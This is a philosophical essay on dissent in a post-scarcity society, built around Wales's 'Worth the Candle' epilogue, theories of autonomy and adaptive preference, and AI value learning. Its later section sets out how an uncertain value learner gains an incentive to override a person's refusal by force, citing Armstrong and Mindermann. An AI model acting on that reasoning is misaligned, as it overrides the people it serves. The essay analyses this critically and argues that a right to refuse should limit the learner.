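# Dissent in a Post-Scarcity Society: Whose Values to Honour, and How to Respond Without Manipulation

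## The person who rejects a society of plenty

A post-scarcity society is one in which material goods and services are available to everyone at no real cost. People have imagined such places at least since the medieval Land of Cockayne, and they have mostly described what the inhabitants would gain. A harder case is the dissenter, an inhabitant who understands the whole arrangement and still rejects it because it conflicts with the values that organise their life. Political philosophers have long asked whose values should prevail in such a conflict, and what a society may do to change a dissenter's mind. Fiction helps with both questions because an author can imagine a world without poverty and disease and examine the problems that remain.

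One such case is the epilogue to *Worth the Candle*, a web novel by Alexander Wales. The novel is 1.65 million words long, according to the fan encyclopedia Fanlore, but an adapted version of the epilogue stands on its own. In it, a single mind of unlimited power called the Authority takes over the universe and ends hunger, illness and poverty within minutes. It sends everyone an avatar, a speaking figure with no feelings of its own, to explain what has happened. A farmer named Rance Su asks his avatar for a stack of gold and gets one nearly as high as his hips. He then learns that gold and his crop are both worthless.

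People can now have whatever they want, except where it affects other thinking beings. They choose among "heavens". The higher ones have few limits, while in the lower ones people still work and can still get hurt. Anyone may also stay on Old Earth, where lifelike actors called 'spians (short for "thespians") replace the people who have left. A 'spian will admit to being one if asked.

The Authority never lies, and it never reads anyone's mind without permission. It asks for consent before most, but not all, of what it does to a person. It heals a ward of sick children first and then offers to make them sick again. It takes children out of abusive homes. On Old Earth, no woman can become pregnant without petitioning it.

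Mercen Honth is teaching a university class when an avatar walks in and his students vanish one by one, each into a private conversation with an avatar. He calls this a show of force, and says that power can coerce people even when its holder does not use it. The avatar agrees that an imbalance of power will always exist between them. He asks whether she would bring the students back if he told her to, and she replies that none of them has asked to come back. She recommends a middle heaven, where he could join other critics and petition the Authority, which reminds him of an old empire that allowed protest only in authorised forms. He lets her mend his bad leg, then waits in the empty classroom in case anyone returns.

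Mark Perperson asks whether requiring permission for births violates autonomy and free will. The avatar says it does, but argues that nobody can consent to their own creation and that the old world often treated children terribly. Mark realises that if he stays at home, he will live in a town of actors, with no new children unless the Authority approves. He calls this a mockery and picks one of the lowest heavens, where real people will do all the work and can injure one another and die, although anyone who withdraws their consent to pain has to leave.

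Randall Vox wants a man named Joyce punished. His avatar answers that nobody deserves punishment. The Authority will stop Joyce from doing more harm and try to correct whatever in his personality caused the wrong. Randall asks whether the avatar has any idea what it is like to know that Joyce gets a heaven too. The avatar offers him a 'spian of Joyce to beat or kill, and Randall accepts, saying he may be more reasonable afterwards.

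The story illustrates a problem, but it is not evidence of how many people would object or how they would take the answers, because Wales stipulates that the Authority is honest and competent and writes both the objections and the replies. The narrator says the Authority proved a "Utopia Incompleteness Theorem", that one person's utopia is always another's dystopia, but the chapter gives no premises or proof. The claim is too strong if taken literally, since two people who want compatible things can share a utopia. The economist Amartya Sen published a real theorem in 1970 about a narrower conflict, between individual liberty and unanimous preference.

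### What plenty leaves scarce

Hammerton's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, distinguishes post-scarcity and post-work societies from a "post-instrumental" one, in which AI could do almost anything better than the person who wanted it done, even that person's self-improvement. A society can be post-scarcity without being post-instrumental. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* objects that even amid material plenty, land would remain finite, and housing could absorb much of the new wealth if people never settle space. Wales's Authority avoids this limit by making more land. Assuming it can do so helps the argument, because any conflict that remains has a cause other than scarcity.

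Mercen looks for what is still scarce by asking about one good after another. The avatar can cut hair, paint pictures, create land and fold space so that every restaurant is one step from the centre of town. She cannot supply enough customers for every restaurant if the customers have to be people, because attention and company are still limited. The Authority could have hidden this shortage by putting each person in a private world of actors without telling them, but it refused because it held that people have a right to the truth. So company is scarce only for those who care whether it is real. Some characters are quite happy with an assistant on the beach, but Mark is not, and no increase in production will help him.

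Rank is scarce as a matter of logic. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom points out that two billionaires who each want the world's biggest yacht can't both have it, however much the economy grows. He also notes that about a century ago the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people four to eight times richer would scarcely need to work. Bostrom estimates that people now work perhaps 25% less and have spent most of the gain on consumption, much of it meant to outdo the neighbours. Holden Karnofsky's *Utopia links* quotes a more sweeping claim from the blog Overcoming Bias, that people praise peace and prosperity while craving fights in which they might rise above others. That psychological claim is speculative, but the yacht argument doesn't depend on it, since it requires only two people who want the same rank.

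Shared places and the power to make rules also stay limited. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's book discusses his suggestion of "utopia-free zones", where a climber on Everest would have no machines to rescue them. Suppose the climber falls into a crevasse and, dying, shouts that they regret the choice. Should they be rescued, and should the law allow zones where rescue never comes? The review treats this as an example of the politics that would remain in utopia. People could choose between zones with and without a safe word to call for rescue, but somebody would still have to decide whether to allow both kinds.

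David Hume makes the classic argument on the other side in *Of Justice* (1751). He imagines nature giving everyone more than their greediest appetite could want, and argues that nobody in that state would ever have thought of justice. I would have no reason to call an object mine if I could replace it with another just as good whenever someone took it. This argument works for gold and for Rance's crop, but it depends on an equally good replacement, and Mercen would accept no replacement for his students.

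*On the Circumstances of Justice* (Tebble, 2016), which examines the conditions that make rules of justice possible and necessary, gives a cleaner counterexample. It builds on G. A. Cohen's point that people with different ideas of a good life may want different things done with the same resources. Tebble imagines a land of total abundance with three doctrines. The first requires its followers to build a certain place of worship. The second requires a different one to be built and the first to be absent. The third forbids places of worship altogether. Although bricks are free, the three groups still need some rule for living together peacefully.

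A defender of Hume might offer each group its own planet. Whether that works depends on where each group wants its doctrine to apply. A separate planet would satisfy the third group if it only wants no temples where its own members live, but no amount of land would satisfy it if it wants no temples anywhere.

Plenty changes the reasons a society can give for refusing someone. Today, a government that denies a small sect its own valley or schools can often say that it has no land or money to spare, and sometimes this is true and sufficient. A post-scarcity government can't give that reason. It has to base a refusal on what other people are owed, or on a judgement that the dissenter would be better off without the thing they ask for, and both are more open to argument than a real shortage.

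### Four kinds of rejection

Some dissenters refuse to live in the new way themselves. Astral Codex Ten asks whether utopians would have their Amish, people who do heavy farm labour and go hungry if the corn fails. Mercen shows a little of this attitude. When the avatar offers him control over the bodily signs that give away his thoughts, he tells her to keep him as he is. A refusal like this burdens other people very little, at least while it involves only adults who can change their minds.

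A dissenter may also lose a social world because other people left it. Mercen is allowed to go on teaching, and the Authority will keep his class the same size. To do that, it would already have to fill about forty percent of the seats with 'spians when he talks to the avatar, and it expects eighty percent of his real students to be gone by the end of the conversation. Each student left freely. Mercen's loss is real, but no student is to blame for it, and the only full remedy would be to keep students in a class they want to leave.

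Randall is bothered that Joyce is comfortable. He could have any pleasure he asked for, but her comfort would still bother him. A preference about how other people live, or how others treat them, is called an external preference. Randall would probably resent the label and say he is demanding justice. Whether or not he is right, his preference is external because satisfying it means doing something to Joyce. The doll of Joyce gives him an outlet for his rage while the real Joyce stays in heaven.

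The last kind of rejection is an objection to being ruled. Mercen could approve of every decision the Authority makes and still object that nobody can overrule it. Hume imagines creatures in a position close to Mercen's, who are rational but far too weak to resist human beings. He writes that they would keep their possessions only by human permission, and that only human compassion would check human will. Hume concludes that humans would owe such creatures gentle treatment but not, strictly, justice. Mercen already has gentle treatment, but he wants a standing that does not depend on anyone's kindness, and better service cannot give him that.

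The same person often holds more than one of these objections. Mark dislikes the actors who would replace his neighbours, and he also dislikes needing permission for a birth. A low heaven with real people in it resolves the first complaint but does much less about the second, because the Authority made that heaven and still removes anyone who withdraws their consent to pain.

### Ignorance, shock and illness

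People can reject a society for reasons that have little to do with their values. Mercen at first objects because he assumes the Authority will decide who goes to which heaven. He mostly drops this objection when the avatar tells him that people choose for themselves, with advice and some limits on moving between heavens. He still objects to the Authority's power, and correcting his facts could not change that, because the avatar has conceded the facts behind this objection. This suggests that we can roughly test for ignorance by giving the person the relevant facts, in a form they can check, and seeing which complaints remain.

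A person in shock needs time more than facts. When Rance looks at his fields, he feels that his life's work has lost its point. He might feel the same in ten years, or he might be happily growing leaves that nobody needs, but neither he nor the avatar can know that ten minutes after the old world ended. Elsewhere, an assistant named Trish tells her owner that the people who dislike the new order either obsess over what is real or hate change. Some surely do hate change, but Mercen's argument about power doesn't depend on that, because it would apply equally to a ruler who had been there for a thousand years. Calling Mark's interest in real neighbours an obsession doesn't answer him either.

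Illness matters when it damages a person's ability to understand or weigh a choice. Garrett Voss, a labourer with an old head injury, agrees to let an avatar restore the clear thinking he had before his accident, and weeps with joy when she does. His case is easy because he wants the repair and remembers what he lost. Rejecting the society can't itself count as evidence of illness, because then every dissenter would be ill by definition. The evidence has to be separate, such as confusion about plain facts or an inability to follow the consequences of a choice.

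### Two questions

Five terms recur in all of these arguments. A preference is a ranking of options, and it may be shallow or brief. Mercen, for example, declines to have his leg mended but accepts a few minutes later. A deep value is a standard that organises a person's life and that the person endorses on reflection. Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values, though philosophers disagree about what makes a value one's own. Consent is permission from someone who understands a proposal and is free to refuse it. The sick children did not consent, although they were glad afterwards. Paternalism is interference with a person against their will for their own good. The rule on births restricts would-be parents mainly for the sake of the children, so it limits liberty but is mostly not paternalistic.

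Deciding whose values should prevail does not settle what the society may do to change a dissenter's mind. The first question concerns what happens in the world, such as whether Joyce suffers or whether Mark's neighbours may leave, while the other concerns how the society treats the person who disagrees. Even if the Authority is right to protect Joyce, we still need to know whether it may argue with Randall, leave him alone with his anger, or dull the anger without asking him. Similarly, even if Mercen is entitled to stay on Old Earth, the avatar might still visit every morning with new arguments for leaving, or use quieter influence, as the Authority already does when it names some heavens "high" in the hope of changing how people think.

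Whose values a society must honour also depends on how it may respond to dissent. If it may alter dissenters by any means that work, it never has to decide whose values should prevail, because it can produce agreement whenever values conflict. Randall's avatar comes close to this position when it says that the Authority will correct Joyce's personality and doesn't mention asking Joyce.

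## What makes a value deep and a person's own

To honour a dissenter's values, a society has to know which of the dissenter's wants are values, and whether those values belong to the dissenter or to whoever shaped them. Mercen Honth, the lecturer who waits in his empty classroom, objects to anyone holding power that the people under it can't overrule. Suppose he is also lonely, and most evenings longs to give in and move to a comfortable heaven. Most of us would think the objection is more truly his than the longing, but philosophers disagree about why.

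### Endorsing and valuing

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) explains what makes a desire a person's own in terms of the person's desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as move to a heaven. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that moves someone to act. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will. He imagines a doctor who wants to crave a drug to understand his addicted patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take it. The doctor has a second-order desire to crave the drug, but no second-order volition for that craving to be his will.

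Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same irresistible craving. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When he takes the drug anyway, he can sensibly complain that a force other than his own moved him, because he had sided with the desire to refrain. A "wanton" addict doesn't care which of his desires wins. A willing addict is delighted with his condition and would renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, although he couldn't have stopped.

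If Mercen wants his objection to govern what he does, and wishes the evening longing would go away, then on this account the objection is his and the longing is not. But this doesn't yet show that the objection is deep. Frankfurt notes that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. My taste for mint ice cream is shallow even if I endorse it without reservation.

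The best-known objection comes from Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975). A second-order volition is itself a desire. If a desire counts as mine only when a higher one backs it, the higher one needs backing too, and the series never ends. If the higher one needs no backing, we have to explain where it gets its authority. Watson argues that adding it to a conflict just increases the number of contenders. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection and replied that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire. The commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question arises. Watson finds this reply either lame or revealing. If decisive commitment is what makes a desire a person's own, the higher-order desires aren't needed, and a person can commit directly to a course of action. This seems to describe Mercen correctly. He asks whether anyone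 should live under such a ruler and concludes that they shouldn't, without inspecting his desires to choose among them.

Watson's own proposal distinguishes valuing something from desiring it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath while seeing nothing good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends they would set out, in a cool moment and without self-deception, as making up a good and defensible life. Some feelings that sound like principles fail this test. A man raised to think divorce wicked may still recoil from it after he has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. His aversion is then only left over from his upbringing and isn't one of his values.

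So we should ask Mercen about unaccountable power when he is calm. He values being free of it if he can still explain what is wrong with it, but not if he no longer believes his reasons and merely flinches at authority. Watson admits that few people have an articulate plan of life, and that a strong desire can colour someone's judgement while it lasts. He also concedes that valuing and desiring are hard to tell apart by behaviour, which makes it hard to infer a dissenter's values from their actions.

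### What a person loses with a deep value

Charles Taylor's *Responsibility for Self* (1976) helps explain what makes a value deep by contrasting two ways of turning down something one wants. A "simple weigher" puts off lunch because waiting will let him both swim and eat. A "strong evaluator" resists the urge to run away because running would be cowardly. The swimmer's conflict is due to circumstances and would disappear with a better timetable, but the strong evaluator's is not, because withstanding cowardly impulses is part of what living courageously means.

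A post-scarcity society can resolve many of the swimmer's conflicts, but it can't let Mercen both accept and refuse a ruler who answers to no one. This suggests a rough sign of depth that suits such a society well. A value is likely to be deep if the person still refuses to agree once agreeing has no practical drawbacks.

Bernard Williams, in the essay *Persons, Character and Morality*, explains what a person may lose by giving up such a value. He starts with "categorical" desires, which don't depend on the assumption that one will be alive. I want dinner tomorrow only on the assumption that I will be alive then, but my wish to finish a book or see my children grow up gives me a reason to be alive. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* lists the features that make such a desire a "ground project", in Williams's term: it is closely tied to the person's existence, gives meaning to their life,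 propels them into the future, and may conflict radically with morality. A ground project needn't be selfish or grand. Williams thought that everyday concerns could be enough, and that a good sign that a life has a point is that the person never asks whether it does.

Someone who loses a ground project may feel that they might as well have died. Williams therefore thought it unreasonable to ask a person to give up, for the good ordering of the world, what gives them any interest in being in it. Suppose Mercen's ground project is teaching real students, as a free man among free people. The avatar can offer him any pleasure in exchange, but if he gives up teaching, he may no longer care about receiving it.

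Most people have several projects and can lose one without despairing, and some who despair later find another. A ground project may also be immoral, so its depth can't determine what other people owe to it. Suppose Randall Vox lives for his revenge on Joyce. We could learn from Williams's account how much Randall would lose by going without it, but Joyce could fairly reply that this is no reason to hurt her.

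### Ann, Beth and the dean

So far, nothing has depended on how Mercen came by his objection. John Christman argued in 1991 that whether a person is autonomous relative to a desire depends on how they came to have it. Mele (1993) quotes his three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. Second, their lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, their reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

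Suppose Mercen learned to distrust rulers from his father, whom a provincial governor had jailed. If he thinks this over and doesn't object to having learned it that way, the distrust is his own. If he discovered instead that a rival of the Authority had planted it by hypnosis, he would probably object, and in that case the distrust would not be his own.

A value that a person acquired in the right way can still stop being their own. Alfred Mele describes an addiction specialist, Alice, who carefully decides to become addicted to heroin so that she can study the experience. Later she judges the experiment too dangerous but can't get rid of the craving. She approved of how the desire arose, so on Christman's original account it stays autonomous for as long as she has it. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) concludes that a person has to keep some control over a value after acquiring it. Christman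 has since revised his test to ask whether the person would feel alienated from the value after sustained reflection in light of how it arose. Weimer doubts that this helps against a thorough manipulator, because the person would be reflecting with a mind the manipulator had already influenced.

Mele's most discussed case shows how thoroughly manipulation could replace a person's values. McKenna (2012) quotes it at length in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to work more. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth, who knows nothing about this, wakes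 up surprised by her new zest for philosophy and decides that her old life must have become stale. She carefully examines her values and finds that they fully support working all day.

Ann and Beth now have the same relevant values and would endorse them equally on reflection. Beth meets Frankfurt's condition because she wants the desires she has, and she meets Watson's because she can defend her idea of a good life in a calm moment. If we still believe that only Ann's devotion is her own, the difference must be in their histories. Mele points to two facts about Beth. The brainwashers bypassed her capacity to assess and revise her values, and she can't now shed the values they installed. Mele calls a value unsheddable when a person can't eradicate it or weaken it much over a given period.

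Defenders of structural accounts, which look only at a person's present psychology, have replied in different ways. Frankfurt accepts that a manipulator could give someone a whole new character, but holds that the person would still be responsible for acting on it, because circumstances beyond our control make all of us what we are. David Shoemaker suggests that implanted motives aren't the victim's own because she can't critically examine or change them. Weimer answers that a clever manipulator would leave her ability to reflect intact and make the new values so central that she would use them to judge everything else.

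McKenna adds his own case, in which a god creates Suzie Instant, a healthy thirty-year-old with false memories of a childhood. The same god creates Suzie Normal as a fertilised egg and leaves her to grow up, and at thirty she matches Suzie Instant exactly. If Suzie Normal acts freely, it seems arbitrary to deny that Suzie Instant does merely because she was created as an adult. And if Suzie Instant acts freely, perhaps Beth does too. McKenna officially takes no side, and he grants that Beth's case supports the opposite conclusion. Unlike Beth, Suzie Instant had no earlier values for anyone to erase.

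Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, defends Frankfurt by pointing out that everyone starts out like Beth. Our first free choices must have come from a character we didn't control, because controlling it would have required an earlier free choice, and so on without end. Cyr draws on a Greg Egan story in which doctors rebuild a man's capacity for pleasure from the brain records of four thousand dead men, and he then sets his own tastes with an imaginary slider. The man concludes that everyone has such an inheritance, and that he has only had to face his a little more starkly. Cyr allows that Beth has less freedom than Ann, but thinks she still has enough to count as free.

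These replies are stronger about blame than about politics. Frankfurt and McKenna mostly ask whether Beth is responsible for what she does next, and someone who thinks she is can still condemn the dean. McKenna says that part of our unease may come from the wrong done to Beth rather than from any present lack of freedom. Brainwashing also makes her contentment poor evidence that her new way of life is good. Suppose the dean had the whole department brainwashed and then cited its unanimous enthusiasm as proof that twelve-hour days are good for philosophers. We might owe each philosopher respect for the values they now have, but their enthusiasm would be evidence only that the brainwashing had worked. Any society that cites its citizens' happiness against a dissenter therefore has to show that it didn't produce that happiness by similar manipulation.

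### Sour grapes

People more often come to want less because they can't get more than because someone has brainwashed them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who fails to reach some grapes and decides that they were sour anyway. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people's wants shrink to fit their options without their noticing. He uses it to criticize the utilitarian idea that justice is a matter of satisfying whatever wants people have. On that view, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm because he doesn't want them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

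Elster distinguishes ceasing to want something because it is out of reach from two innocent ways of changing one's mind. One is deliberate, as when Stoics train themselves to want less. The other is learning from experience. Someone who moves from the country to a city and comes to prefer the city has learned something if the preference survives a move back. If the preference reverses with every move, it only reflects the available options. Elster also describes people with the opposite habit, who want a thing because it is out of reach.

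A farmer who grew up poor may have come to think hard work noble when he had no choice but to work. The Authority now offers him leisure. If his conviction fades after a year of it, the conviction was probably sour grapes, but if he still prefers to dig, Elster's explanation looks much weaker. Elster argued that necessity can't shape a person's desire to do something if they are free both to do it and not to do it. A dissenter surrounded by plenty comes closer to meeting that condition than almost anyone in history. The test isn't perfect, because a habit can outlive the poverty that caused it, just as the recoil from divorce outlived the belief in Watson's example.

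Serene Khader wrote *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) with development workers in mind, who may meet a woman who eats last and least in her family and says she prefers it. Khader resists the conclusion that such a woman has no autonomy, since she may be bargaining shrewdly with poor options, going short of food to keep her husband's support. For Khader, a preference is adaptive in the worrying sense when it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, it arose under conditions that don't support that flourishing, and we would expect it to change under better ones. A preference that seems to meet these criteria gives outsiders a reason to talk with the person, who may well correct them, but doesn't entitle them to overrule her. Khader also insists that a person who has adapted in one part of life may see clearly in the rest.

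### Discounting values that hardship formed

Someone who wanted to set aside Mercen's objection, or the farmer's, might argue as follows:

1. A society has to honour only those values that are a person's own.
2. A value is not a person's own if circumstances they didn't choose produced it.
3. Hardship that the dissenter didn't choose produced the dissenter's values.
4. Therefore the society doesn't have to honour them.

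The argument is valid, and in some cases hardship did produce the value. The weak premise is that values produced by unchosen circumstances are not a person's own. Nobody chooses to grow up in comfort either. A child raised in the post-scarcity society learns from parents, teachers and daily life to find it normal, and has no more say in this than a child raised in famine. If unchosen causes disqualify values, they disqualify the majority's contentment, which the society meant to cite in its own favour, as well as the dissenter's objection. The society would then have nobody's values left to honour.

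A defender could restrict the claim to circumstances that were bad for the person. This breaks the symmetry without good reason, since an experience can be bad for someone and still teach them something. A child who burns a hand on a stove learns that stoves can be dangerous. Mercen, in the version where a governor jailed his father, may know more about unaccountable power than people who have known only a kind ruler. He may also have drawn too broad a lesson and see every official as a tyrant. We can't tell which from the fact that he suffered, so we have to examine his reasons.

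Another repair would target values that fit a person's circumstances too neatly. This would apply to the fox, but also to contented citizens, who like exactly what they have. It mostly wouldn't apply to dissenters, because their values don't fit their circumstances.

The defender would do better to argue that hardship has damaged the dissenter's judgement. Years of fear or hunger can leave someone unable to consider alternatives, and then their refusal deserves less weight. But this argument needs evidence about the particular person, and the society has to apply the same test to its supporters. In Wales's story, hardship can't explain the disagreement, because Mercen's students grew up in the same poor and dangerous world as he did, and most of them leave for the heavens.

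Khader's account treats hunger and plenty differently because hunger is bad for basic flourishing and plenty is good for it, and this seems to be the one asymmetry worth keeping. But the account applies only to values that themselves damage basic flourishing, and wanting a say over one's rulers isn't one of them. It also depends on what counts as basic. Food, health and safety are easy to agree on, but a society that added "being at ease with our institutions" to the list would in effect be treating dissent as an illness.

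### Huxley's citizens and the Savage

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) makes the comparison especially hard. The World State grows its people in bottles and settles each one's caste before birth. To make future factory workers hate books and flowers, nurses show them both as babies, then terrify them with sirens and electric shocks. Sleeping children hear recorded lessons about how lucky they are to belong to their caste. Adults have plentiful goods, easy sex and soma, a drug that takes away sadness, and nearly everyone is happy.

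Robert Kane, in a passage that McKenna quotes, groups the novel with B. F. Skinner's *Walden Two* as a study of covert control that never constrains anyone. Skinner's residents can do whatever they want because they have been conditioned since childhood to want only what they can have. They endorse their desires wholeheartedly and so pass Frankfurt's test, but Kane concludes that they lack free will in a deeper sense because they didn't originate their own purposes. If Cyr is right that nobody does, Kane's standard is too demanding. We need an account of how the World State's nurses differ from ordinary parents.

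Some of the citizens fail Watson's test. Lenina Crowne, who works at the hatchery, answers awkward questions with slogans that she learned in her sleep and can hardly defend. Fewer of the clever citizens fail it. In the novel's opening, students tour the hatchery and eagerly take notes while babies scream from the nurses' shocks. The students know how conditioning works and don't mind it, so they would pass Christman's test about origins too, if he didn't also require that nothing inhibit their self-reflection. Mele's test needs adjusting because a baby has almost no judgement to bypass, so we can ask instead whether an upbringing lets judgement grow. Parents who teach a child their religion may hope that it lasts, but at twenty the child can read other books and leave, whereas the nurses shock babies so that they will never read books as adults.

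The same question applies to John, the novel's dissenter, whom the citizens call the Savage. He grows up poor on a reservation in New Mexico with a mother from the World State. The villagers whip her and shut him out of their rites, and he learns to understand his life by reading Shakespeare. When he reaches London, he rejects it and tells Mustapha Mond, a World Controller, that he claims the right to be unhappy. He retreats to a lighthouse, whips himself to drive out desire, and hangs himself after crowds come to watch.

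Hardship formed John's values as surely as recordings formed Lenina's, and some of them look bad on any account. His self-punishment closely fits Khader's description because it wrecks his health, he learned it in misery, and he might not have learned it in a kinder childhood. But his love of poetry and his wish to know the truth harm nobody, and he can give reasons for them that Mond takes seriously. Discounting all his values because he whips himself would ignore Khader's warning that people adapt in some parts of life and not in others. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley regretted offering John only two lives, one insane and the other in some respects hardly less abnormal.

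Mond has been through the conditioning, yet he has read the forbidden books and was once a gifted physicist. As a young man he had to choose between exile to an island, where he could have continued his science, and a career that led to the Controllers' council. He chose the council, and he can say what he gave up. His approval of the World State is better evidence in its favour than Lenina's, although he is one of the ten men who run it.

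## What others can learn about a dissenter's values

If the society accepts that it owes something to Mercen's deep values, it still has to find out what they are, and Watson concedes that valuing and desiring look much alike to an observer. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied this problem closely because they want machines to act on human values, which nobody knows how to write out as a program. They use the term "value learning" for the attempt to infer what a person values from what they do, say or approve. Most of their findings apply to any learner, including a civil servant or an old friend.

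Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, uses a chess program to explain what such a learner is looking for. AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned to value its queen by playing itself. But it will give up the queen whenever that wins the game, so the queen has instrumental value, as a means to something else, while winning has final value. A long record of good decisions would address Mercen's concern if he wants a way to overrule the Authority only because he expects it to make mistakes, but not if he wants it for its own sake. He would sign the same petition in either case, so his signature doesn't show which reason he has.

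### Planners and rewards

In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner watches a person and works out which goals would make their behaviour sensible. The learner must therefore make an assumption about how sensible the person is. Researchers usually assume people choose the best option, perhaps with random slips, but real mistakes follow patterns. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods such as wine and chocolate. A learner who assumed those offers reflected what people value would conclude that a person's number affects how much they like chocolate.

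Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a learner could work out both a person's goals and their mistakes from their behaviour. They model the person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p. R scores how much the person values each action in each situation, and p is whatever turns those values into behaviour, biases included. The behaviour, π, is a complete list of what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The learner knows π perfectly, so further watching can't help, and must try to recover p and R from it.

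Others can't infer a dissenter's values from behaviour without further assumptions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour) connects the two. One such planner produces that behaviour whatever reward function it receives. A learner who acts on the wrong reward function may also do great damage. Whatever the learner does, some reward function that fits the dissenter's behaviour makes the learner's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

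Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would output the planner and the reward function. The person might value nothing and act this way regardless, value whatever they happen to be doing at each moment for its own sake, or hate everything they do and always pick what they hate most. Each of these explanations needs a program barely longer than one that outputs the behaviour alone, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, because it has to reproduce the behaviour.

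Sensible explanations of a person's behaviour have a similar problem. If a planner and a reward function together fit the behaviour, so do their negatives, which describe a person who wants the opposite and plans against their own wants. The program describing this second person is barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell what someone most wants from what they most want to avoid.

Program length depends on the programming language, and the proof assumes a language in which operations like adding a minus sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because a full account of anyone's biases would need so much detail. But the minus signs alone are enough to show that simplicity doesn't select the right answer.

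Nobody would conclude that Mercen hates everything he does. Armstrong and Mindermann say that we rule this out with "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as choosing well. We can't derive these assumptions from watching behaviour, because we need them to interpret it. People share many of them, which is why friends can usually read each other, but they don't share them all. Americans and Indians in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people in another disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational. A society's shared assumptions are likely to be least reliable when it applies them to a dissenter, who disagrees with his neighbours about what is worth wanting.

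### A man who keeps his limp

Suppose Ivo, who has limped since childhood, turns down an avatar's offer to mend his leg at once and without pain. He may value a body that nobody has altered, in which case he has chosen well. Or he may value health as much as anyone and have chosen badly because he distrusts the avatar. His refusal is consistent with both explanations. If he values an unaltered body, respecting him means leaving him alone and probably not asking again every week. If he refused out of distrust, it means helping him check whether that distrust is justified, since he is missing something he wants.

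Watching Ivo for longer will eliminate some readings of his behaviour, but some planner will always reconcile it with more than one set of values. If a human surgeon whom he has known for years offers the same repair and he accepts, we can rule out that he values an unaltered body. He may still have wanted not to owe his leg to a ruler, and chosen well both times, or he may have wanted a working leg all along and have a mistaken fear of avatars.

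Asking a dissenter what he values is usually the best way to find out, but we have to assume that people mostly mean what they say and know their own reasons. Speech needs interpreting, like any other behaviour. A frightened man might give a principled reason because it sounds better than fear. People's reports of their own values can even change with the order of the questions.

We might also assume that people's choices reveal more about their values when they are calm and have checked the facts than when they are afraid. Ivo could then have a year to think, with an open record of every leg the avatars have mended. If he accepts after that, he was probably just afraid, and if he still refuses, we should credit him with a value. I think this is a good assumption, and it is close to Watson's cool moment. But Ivo's behaviour can't show that he judges better when calm. Mercen might say that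 a year of comfort dulls people to a danger they were right to fear.

A worse assumption is that nobody in their right mind turns down free health. It decides the case against Ivo whatever he does, because every refusal is treated as further proof that he chooses badly. Most citizens would find it obvious, so a society could adopt it without noticing. We can at least require that some possible behaviour would count in the dissenter's favour.

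Even a reasonable learner has an incentive to take over. If the outcome Ivo really wants scores 1 and the other scores −1, and the learner is 80% sure that he wants a healthy leg, then mending it by force has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and leaving him alone has −0.6. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, too, a machine with the power to override the choices of a less than fully rational person can serve that person's reward function better by doing so. They call this the darker side of an argument that robots shouldn't blindly obey irrational people, and they admit that their model doesn't yet capture self-determination.

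We could also count how much Ivo minds being forced. If that scores −2 on the same scale, mending his leg against his will scores −1.4 overall, and the learner should leave him alone. But the learner has to estimate that value too, from the same ambiguous behaviour, and may get it wrong for the same reasons. This is a reason to treat Ivo's right to refuse as a limit on what the learner may do, and not just as one more quantity to estimate.

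All of this also assumes that a person's actions reflect a single scale of better and worse. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as basic, either in describing people or in deciding what to do for them. It uses "preferentist" for a family of views that includes the claim that people act roughly to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences. Ivo's case shows that a ranking leaves out a person's reasons. Another man might also rank the limp above the avatar's cure, but only because he can't be bothered to stand still for it. His ranking would match Ivo's, but if Ivo is acting on principle, he would betray that principle by giving in. A learner has to hear Ivo's reasons to find this out, and more data about his choices may not help.

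### What Mercen would want if he knew more

Some proposals use a person's extrapolated values instead of their present ones. These are the values they would supposedly hold if they were better informed and more reflective. The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not really help him, because his "volition" is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

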